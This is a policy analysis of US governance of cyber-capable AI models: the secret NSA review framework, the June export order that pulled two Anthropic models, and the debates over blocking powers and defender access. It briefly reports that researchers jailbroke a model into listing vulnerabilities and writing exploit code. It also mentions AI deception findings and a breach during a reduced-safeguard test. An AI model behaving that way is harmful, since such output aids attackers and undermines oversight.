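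Protect Democracy asked for the text of the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participants, along with similar records about the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws. It did not ask for the classified tests or the threshold. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that Trump's order makes only the benchmarking classified.

Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its AI framework. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders would not learn the evaluation criteria, who the trusted partners were, or even which companies the government had invited.

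The government released 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the AI evaluation framework only "very partly". The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government then refused to release the key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

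Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October and the list of documents that came with it. The government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of presidential communications and internal deliberations.
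- A draft of the executive order from 24 May includes discussion of the legal authority for the programme. The government withheld it as internal and privileged.
- Another 28 records, almost all of them emails, told AI labs which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. The government cited national security, the 2015 law and commercial confidentiality, since it had drawn the partners from customer lists that were confidential.

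The case for keeping the customer list secret seems stronger than the case for keeping the whole framework secret. Companies don't normally publish their customer lists, and a list of organisations with early access to a hacking model would interest thieves. For the framework, the letter warned that disclosure could "cause grave damage to national security", and the exemption it relied on covers only classified information. But in August a White House official told reporters that the framework was unclassified and that the administration still didn't intend to broadcast it. The government may have classified the document later, or the official may have been imprecise. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds.

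The emails in the list of records date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials began clearing partners a day before OpenAI's preview and weeks before the framework was ready. The list also refers to customer lists, which suggests that a developer proposes organisations it already serves and the government approves them. If so, a water company or an open-source project that isn't already a customer has little chance of getting access, however important its systems are.

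As of December 2026, the public knows the outline of the system but very little about how the government uses it.

| Part of the system | What is public | What is secret |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and threshold | They measure advanced cyber capability, and the Director of the NSA decides which models are covered | The tests, the threshold and the models designated so far |
| Framework | Its date and length, the outline in Trump's order, and the reported exemption of open-weight models | The text |
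| Developers | Several companies that attended the August meeting | The full list of those taking part |
| Trusted partners | About 20 organisations had early access to GPT-5.6 | Their names and the criteria for choosing them |
| Results | CAISI tested GPT-5.6 before its wide release | The findings |

### How Britain does it

Britain also relies on developers agreeing to let AISI test their models. AISI publishes many of the results. After Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, the institute published how it had set up the test and how far the model had got. In another test report, published shortly before the August meeting at the White House, AISI warned of unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks by leading models.

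Publication lets outside researchers compare AISI's findings with their own and notice mistakes. It also gives defenders who will never be trusted partners some warning of coming threats. An attacker learns little from a score on a simulated network. But AISI depends on developers' goodwill, and a company that disliked its reports could stop cooperating. A public test is also less useful for questions that can't be answered without classified information.

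The US government could do both, with a public report on general ability and a classified one on particular threats. It had been moving toward this. CAISI published reports on the models it reviewed until administration officials told it to pause them while agencies put Trump's order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported the pause, citing The Wall Street Journal, and described a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

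### The NSA as examiner and judge

Secrecy matters more because the NSA has so much control over the result. It leads the work on the benchmark, and its director then decides which models are covered. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argued that nobody outside this process has both the expertise and the position to catch an error. The director must consult other officials, but most of their agencies helped design the same system.

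A dangerous model could be released without review if the benchmark misses an important skill, and defenders could be kept waiting for a safe model if the benchmark overstates the danger. The law firm Ropes & Gray added that developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered, and that the process lacks the public comment period that usually comes with federal standards.

Liu proposed using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. They have secure facilities and experience of both AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on funding from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepted that another assessor would add delay and expense but thought both manageable, because the centres already work for the Defense Department.

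This would probably catch technical mistakes. It would do less to reassure people who distrust the government, because the centres depend on the NSA's parent department. Publishing some test results, as AISI does, would open the process to people without such ties.

### What counts as a covered model

The NSA has to define which models count as covered frontier models, and the boundary may shift. Nguyen called this definition the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out. A model that looks ordinary when tested alone may be capable of powerful attacks when someone connects it to other software and lets it work on real networks. He therefore wanted the government to assess whole systems, including the tools and data around the model.

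When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it acknowledged in discussing its own thresholds that a benchmark can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. An NSA test would have the same weakness, even with better information about threats. The government could reduce the problem by retesting a model as the tools around it improve, but Section 3 only provides for access before release.

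The breadth of the definition also determines how much work reviewers have. Nguyen warned that a narrow definition lets dangerous systems through, while a broad one exhausts the few people able to test them. The government has fewer of these people since it cut its cybersecurity workforce, and showing the NSA every model, as it wants, would stretch them further. Officials may then rely on developers' own experts, as they did with GPT-5.6. This speeds up the review but makes it less independent.

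Ferren doubted that even a good review could do much. He thought it would be hard to build a model that sells but is useless for malicious hacking. On that view, a test before release mostly gives officials a warning and defenders some time.

### Discretion over firms and partners

Section 3 contains no criteria for trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST, the federal standards agency, to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. This seems the easiest of the proposed reforms, since publishing a rule such as "operates a regional power grid" would reveal nothing about the classified tests. Anthropic already publishes what it requires of applicants to its programme.

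Without criteria for who gets early access, officials can grant it as a favour. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the review but acknowledged that it lets officials pick winners and losers, and that those left out may be less prepared for new attacks. Early access also gives companies a commercial advantage. A security company that gets a new model in June can find and fix flaws for its customers while its competitors wait until July.

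Critics also fear that the government will use its discretion to punish companies. In February the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) cited the administration's retaliation against AI companies as a reason not to trust it with secret rules. An official could hurt a company and help a rival without banning the company's model, by testing it slowly or approving only a few partners.

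There is no public evidence that officials have treated companies unfairly in a review. They delayed OpenAI's model even though OpenAI was on better terms with the administration than Anthropic was. But the lack of evidence means less because the government withholds the partner lists, the criteria and the test results. Without those records, even officials who had treated every company fairly would find it hard to prove.

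Making review voluntary gives companies limited protection from pressure to take part. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the arrangement a system of soft compliance in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. She argued that a developer has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Ropes & Gray expected milder pressure, with companies risking their reputations if they stay out as their peers join.

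A developer that suspects unfair treatment has no obvious place to complain. According to 高, the White House had not put one official in charge by August, and the National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were leading the work together. Trump's order also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

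## The case for government power to block access

The review system that Trump set up in June gives officials an early look at a model but no power to stop its release. Supporters of a legal power to block access want the government to be able to act when it disagrees with a developer about a danger. The US government has done so once, in June 2026, when it used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market for eighteen days. Both supporters and opponents of a blocking power now cite that case.

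### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release. That Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order would cover a British engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking it. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to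 comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and switched off both models for everyone.

The only reason the letter gave was a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. It didn't explain what those services could do with them.

The more specific reason reported was that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it list software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic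 replied that officials had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws were minor and already known.

Officials may have had other worries. In his Council on Foreign Relations article, Ferren mentioned reports that unauthorised people had got into restricted models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says the government was concerned that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. Either worry would fit the letter's language about foreign intelligence better than the Amazon report does, but outsiders can't tell how much weight officials gave either one.

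In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order at a House hearing. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had done its own evaluation, and he named CAISI as the part of the department that does such work. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is true, the department's own testers had a higher opinion of the product than the order implies.

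### How the order ended

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor put the list at more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, and Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time. He cited "significant progress" in the talks, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

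Fable 5, the version with strong safeguards, was still unavailable when the version without them came back. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about unknown users, since anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The withdrawal covered both models, although S&P Global later called it a partial reversal. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only for the approved US organisations, and Anthropic said it was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners, including foreign ones. Officials therefore kept a say in who used Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended.

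Anthropic's one technical change was to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so the settlement inconveniences honest users too.

According to Lutnick's letter of 30 June, Anthropic also promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, the company went further and offered officials expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, computing power for government research, and its threat reports before publication.

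The exact terms are secret, according to Spencer Fane. Commerce can bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter doesn't include criteria for that decision or guarantee Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### The law behind the order

BIS controls exports under the Export Administration Regulations, which are authorized by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It usually publishes a rule that applies to every exporter. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public comment.

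BIS has often sent such letters to American companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says those letters concerned particular customers with possible links to weapons programmes. Kessler told the House that the letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. No such review took place before the Anthropic letter.

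Lutnick relied on two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

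The second provision concerns listed countries, but the order covered every foreigner. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this ground, but it accepted that the models' reported hacking ability gave the government some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services.

A more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export. When a customer in Toronto uses Fable 5, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a foreigner who uses software over the internet, without receiving its code or underlying technology, has not received an export. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown took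 the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked the power to control remote access.

Commerce needed a different rule for foreigners inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to them counts as a "deemed export" to their home country. This probably covers a foreign Anthropic employee who works directly with the weights. It fits ordinary users poorly because they see only the model's replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release of it.

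The government could reply that a model's answers reveal some of the model. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude. The Harvard essay compares distillation with recovering a program's source code from its compiled version, which is also possible but laborious. The deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs anyway, so the comparison doesn't support Commerce's position.

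Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggested another legal argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a reply that helped someone carry out a cyberattack might itself qualify. This would avoid the question of whether the model itself had been exported. But the letter, which Bloomberg published the day after Rozenshtein's article, controlled the models as a whole and didn't single out dangerous replies.

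Rozenshtein still considered the legal basis plausible, and better than the one for the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. But BIS's past statements make the case against this legal basis look stronger. Mayer Brown also described a less doubtful approach for the future, in which BIS could publish a temporary control that set technical thresholds and applied to every developer. Other companies would then know which models the government considered dangerous.

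### The customer lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company whose developers work in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. According to The Next Web (2026), the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its product (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026). It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Business Today, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department*, 2026).

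The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency actions. A challenger therefore has to show a more serious fault than poor reasoning, such as Commerce exceeding its powers. Legion made that claim, arguing in part that using a model remotely is not an export. It also argued that Fable 5 and its replies are "informational materials", which a separate law on economic emergencies protects from this kind of restriction.

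Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. By early December 2026 there was no public report of a ruling or a dismissal in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. A judge could decide that the withdrawal left nothing to rule on, but Legion could answer that Lutnick expressly kept the option of issuing the order again. Until a court or Congress settles whether the order is lawful, Commerce can repeat it and developers can't be sure of its legality.

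### Why a government might need such a power

If Fable 5 really was giving foreign spies a new way to break into networks, the government couldn't safely wait for a new rule. Officials can't take back an exploit that a hostile intelligence service has already obtained, but they can restore a model they shut down by mistake, with some harm to its customers. Congress would have needed at least months to pass a law, while the letter took effect the same evening.

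The government also needed a way to overrule the developer. Earlier that month, Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, so withdrawing its best product would have been embarrassing and expensive. A company in that position is a poor final judge of how serious a flaw in its own safeguards is. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting the consumer product ahead of safety. But the person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the administration had contacted the company on the Friday. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had only hours to respond before the order arrived.

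Kessler thought the order would also make other developers more willing to cooperate. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward, Kessler said developers had now seen that his bureau could restrict a model's spread, according to S&P Global. That threat adds a penalty that Trump's order of 2 June left out of the voluntary review, which also makes the review less voluntary.

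Anthropic had itself argued that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a government will eventually believe you "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release" (quoted with other early reactions in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Girnus had a point, though Anthropic's warnings were about the model without safeguards, and it had added safeguards to Fable 5 because of the dangers it had described.

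The government's case is weakest in its evidence that Fable 5 added to the danger. Anthropic repeated the tasks in Amazon's report with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration exploit. All those models stayed on sale during the ban, so a foreign spy could have used them instead.

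Anthropic's tests don't completely settle the matter, because they covered only what Amazon had demonstrated. A more skilled attacker might have got more out of the same technique. Anthropic says the technique unlocked nothing unique to Mythos. Commerce has published no evidence to the contrary, although its lawyers and testers have had good reason to look for some.

Governments and developers had no common scale for how bad a jailbreak is, which was part of the trouble. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. An agreed scale would get officials and developers to argue about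 the same facts, though they would still disagree about them.

### Secret reasons and unequal treatment

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence the department had, whether it had held other models to the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice steps that the Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control.

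A developer can't follow a standard that nobody has stated. Anthropic argued that if any narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model, because none has safeguards that resist every jailbreak. Lutnick presumably didn't intend a rule that strict. But he never said what the rule was, and Kessler told the House in July that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

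Critics also suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. In a separate case about the Pentagon's blacklisting, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record for those measures "slim". Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, wrote on X that he couldn't tell whether the export order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

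There is some evidence that officials acted out of caution rather than because of their feud with Anthropic. Two weeks later they also held back GPT-5.6 from OpenAI, with which they had no comparable feud. But they sent OpenAI a request before its launch, which gave it time to plan, whereas they sent Anthropic an order, backed by criminal penalties, three days after its launch. Commerce could have answered the suspicion that the feud motivated its order by publishing its reasons.

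### The cost to defenders and customers

The order took Mythos 5 away from the organisations that Anthropic had chosen to find and fix flaws in important software. Ferren pointed out that the White House's own strategy relied on such organisations to patch as much as possible before rival countries had similar models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Rozenshtein noted that a ban on Anthropic's foreign staff could also exclude some of the researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

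The loss was limited. The approved organisations went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws went unfixed as a result.

Ordinary customers had no warning either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to check whether their internal tools were sending requests to blocked models that no one had chosen. Spencer Fane noted that, under many contracts, an eighteen-day shutdown is too long for the credits that suppliers give for brief outages and may be too short to let a customer cancel. The firm expects customers to start asking suppliers to prove that they can switch to another model.

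### How allies reacted

Two days after the ban began, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney commented on it to reporters in Ireland, on his way to a summit in France of the G7, the group of seven large democracies. Some accounts, including Ferren's, wrongly describe his comments as a warning made to the group's leaders. He said nobody had done anything wrong but blamed "overreliance on certain models", as quoted in Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). He said the mistake would be to accept the situation and not diversify.

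Carney, who used to run central banks, compared the danger to the financial crisis of 2008, when banks depended on each other so heavily that trouble at one spread to the rest (The Next Web, *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). His point applies whether a shutdown is caused by a government order, a technical fault or a bankruptcy, because a company that has built its security monitoring around one American model is in the same trouble in each case.

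Andrea Renda, research director of a European think tank, expected the order to be a "key topic" in the summit's AI discussion, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated that they depended on decisions made in Washington. The exemption of 26 June covered only US institutions. Britain had particular reason to feel slighted, because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and the order then barred British citizens from using the model.

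Allies have few quick alternatives, since the strongest models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese. But the United States can control access only to models that people choose to use. Ferren wanted allies to adopt American AI over Chinese AI, and he warned that they won't if Washington can cut them off without notice. An order that pushes allies toward downloadable Chinese models would leave the US government with less control than before.

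### Proposals to put the power into a statute

Anthropic accepted that the government should have the power to block access, but objected to how it had used that power. Two days before the order, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, published an essay calling for stronger regulation of frontier models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates its own development. Under his proposal, the government could block a model if outside assessors found that it posed unacceptable risks.

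Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework that came with the essay, limits the blocking power to models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic asks governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators and to make sure these evaluators have funding and enough access to the models. Amodei also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

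Under such a law, Commerce would have had to show an outside assessor that Fable 5 was dangerous before it could keep the model off the market. Judging by Anthropic's tests, Commerce might have failed to do so. The process would have been slower, a serious drawback if the danger is real. Congress could reduce the delay by allowing a short emergency suspension that lapses unless officials present their evidence to a judge or an independent panel, in secret if necessary.

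*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a law on frontier developers. The essay appeared on 30 November, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

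Unlike the export order, the November plan also covers models that no customer has used. This would matter for hacking because a power to block releases would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal OpenAI test with reduced safeguards. Evaluators inside the company might at least have questioned how well the test was isolated from the internet.

OpenAI also wants binding rules. In September it asked Congress to pass mandatory national requirements before the session ended, including independent assessment, incident reports and pre-release evaluations (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The company wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development called for more than voluntary commitments. It added that several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress, and that it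 expected to support a bill that materially raised the standard, even an imperfect one.

OpenAI's cybersecurity blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, calls on governments to set security requirements for four groups: developers, services that host and run models, organisations that offer them to the public, and users. Including hosting services is useful because American law can reach an American company that runs a Chinese open-weight model for paying customers, even though the model's developer may be beyond its reach. OpenAI also wants stronger public bodies for testing models before release, and more advanced AI for defenders.

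Anthropic and OpenAI would give the government different kinds of influence over access. Anthropic explicitly asks for the government to have the power to block access. OpenAI's blueprint puts more emphasis on securing systems and equipping defenders during the "defender's window", its term for the period before the same tools are widely available to attackers.

Some members of Congress also want binding rules. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

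### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks has long accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them for their own benefit. Kahn quotes him on the company's "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks had also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic more generally.

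Anthropic can easily afford evaluators, audits and lawyers, but a new competitor may not be able to. A rule that slows the most advanced work could also protect the companies that already lead. And a developer that publishes its weights can't promise to withdraw a dangerous model, so a law that relies on withdrawal would favor companies that sell access to models on their own servers.

Amodei (2026) acknowledged in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that people had accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture, and said it had argued for regulation anyway. This shows persistence but doesn't answer the accusation. Anthropic's experience in June is a better reply, because it had just lost its two best models for eighteen days to a blocking power and still asked Congress to create a permanent one. OpenAI's support for binding rules is weaker evidence than it might seem, because two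 leading companies can share an interest in keeping out a third.

Dave Karpf also criticizes Amodei but reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Sacks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees that an unrestrained commercial race is dangerous and that regulation can change what companies do. He objects to letting the company that is winning the race decide how to slow it, especially while it prepares to sell shares and tells investors about a $30 trillion market. His objection is a reason for Congress to write the law itself rather than start from Anthropic's draft.

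How plausible Sacks's charge is depends on the details of a bill. A law would do little for Anthropic's market position if it exempted small developers and had the government assign the evaluators. His charge would fit much better if the law let each developer hire its own evaluators and imposed the same fixed costs on every entrant.

### What state and European law can compel

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models that deal partly with cyber risk. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the state laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) covers audits.

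| Law | Start date | Main duties for large developers | Can an authority stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No |
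| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Yes, within the EU |

The state laws mostly require developers to publish their plans and report what goes wrong. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is little to a business that earns billions a quarter. A developer that publishes a cautious policy on hacking and then ignores it risks a penalty, but the state can't decide what the policy says.

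California's SB 53 also leaves a gap. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition may not cover a criminal who directs a model step by step through a break-in, which is the misuse that access tiers are meant to prevent.

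OpenAI wants Congress to build on these laws. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the states already agree on enough to form the basis of a single national system. It also argues that the federal government should lead the testing through CAISI, because no state has the same expertise or access to intelligence.

European law goes furthest. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists offensive hacking among those risks. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

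None of the four laws lets an authority draw up a list of approved users, as Lutnick did on 26 June. The Commission might get close by asking a developer to restrict a model to vetted defenders, but the developer would still do the vetting. The Commission also can't make an American company offer a model in Europe, so it has no remedy when Washington cuts Europeans off.

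## The case for wide access for defenders

Access tiers, government reviews and blocking powers all keep a strong model from some of the people who want it, at least for a while. Supporters of wide access think these limits mostly hurt defenders, because a hospital or a volunteer maintainer follows the rules and goes without, while attackers use another model or find a way around the safeguards.

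Matthew Ferren, who used to work on military cyber strategy at the US Defense Department, argued in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations on 22 June that AI security tools should reach as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers got them too. The export order against Anthropic was still in force at the time.

### Ferren's argument

Ferren points to two established practices in computer security. Open-source projects publish their code, so attackers can study it, but so can anyone who wants to find and fix mistakes. Bug bounties invite outsiders to look for flaws. Both practices expose flaws that might have stayed hidden, but Ferren thinks they still make software more resilient.

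Wide access to these models is more like open-source software than like a bug bounty program. A bounty hunter reports a flaw to the company, usually under rules against publishing it before there is a fix, while someone who uses a widely available model to find a flaw can do anything with that knowledge. Bug bounties are therefore at least as good an argument for the vetted access that OpenAI and Anthropic already offer as for access for everyone.

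Ferren also expects rival states to get similar capabilities whatever the US government does, by jailbreaking public models, getting into restricted ones or building their own. He cited estimates that China's best models were three to eight months behind. If he is right, the United States has a short time to patch its software, and defenders who can't get the tools lose some of that time.

He would still keep some restrictions. He called Anthropic's Project Glasswing a strong start and accepted that developers and the government should sometimes hold a capability back, as long as they decide openly and consistently. He also wanted tighter controls on the chips China can buy.

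The free-market think tank R Street wants the market to decide who gets frontier models. In its example, a bank and an attacker have the same model. The bank can continuously scan its own source code and permanently fix any flaws it finds. The attacker can only exploit flaws that the bank hasn't fixed yet.

A bank is a favourable example because it writes much of its own software and employs people to fix it. A small hospital mostly runs software bought from suppliers and usually can't read or change the code, so even with the best model it would have to wait for the supplier's patch.

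### What the argument depends on

The case for wide access depends on which models attackers could use without it. If attackers already have equally good models, restricting access only takes tools from defenders, so wide access is better even if there are few defenders and software always has more flaws to find. If attackers are months behind, wide access gives some of them better models sooner, and supporters have to show that the additional defenders would fix flaws faster than the additional attackers could exploit them.

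In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. If the lag is that short, restricting a year-old capability does little to stop a competent attacker, but restricting a new one might still help.

R Street thinks attackers have already caught up. It cites a test by Aisle, a start-up that helps companies fix vulnerabilities. Aisle tried eight models on a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos, and all eight detected it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. But Aisle had given the models the relevant code, so they didn't have to search the rest of the operating system for the flaw.

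Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that defenders have the advantage even when both sides have the same tools. They far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. He also thinks AI helps attackers less, because a skilled team can already break into any organisation it wants by traditional means.

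That last point doesn't apply to unskilled attackers, who have much more to gain from a good model. Numbers also help defenders less than Saxe suggests. A fix to Linux protects everyone who installs it, but security teams that each guard their own network can't do much for a hospital that a criminal targets. Defenders also need to know how to use their resources. Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, agrees that they have more people and computing power but warns that these don't "convert automatically" into better defence.

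Supporters also disagree about whether defenders can ever find every flaw in their software. In April, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, declared in *The zero-days are numbered* that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could at last find them all. Attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months of expensive effort looking for a single flaw. If a model makes every flaw cheap to find, the software's owner can find them too. Mozilla added that it hadn't seen AI find any flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

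Fixing a given number of flaws protects a program more when it has fewer flaws in total. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its owner fixes 80. If an attacker has found one of the original 100 at random, there is an 80 percent chance that it no longer works. If the program has 10,000 flaws, the same 80 fixes reduce that chance to less than 1 percent. The owner's fixes are more likely to stop the attacker if both sides use the same model, because they will tend to find the same flaws.

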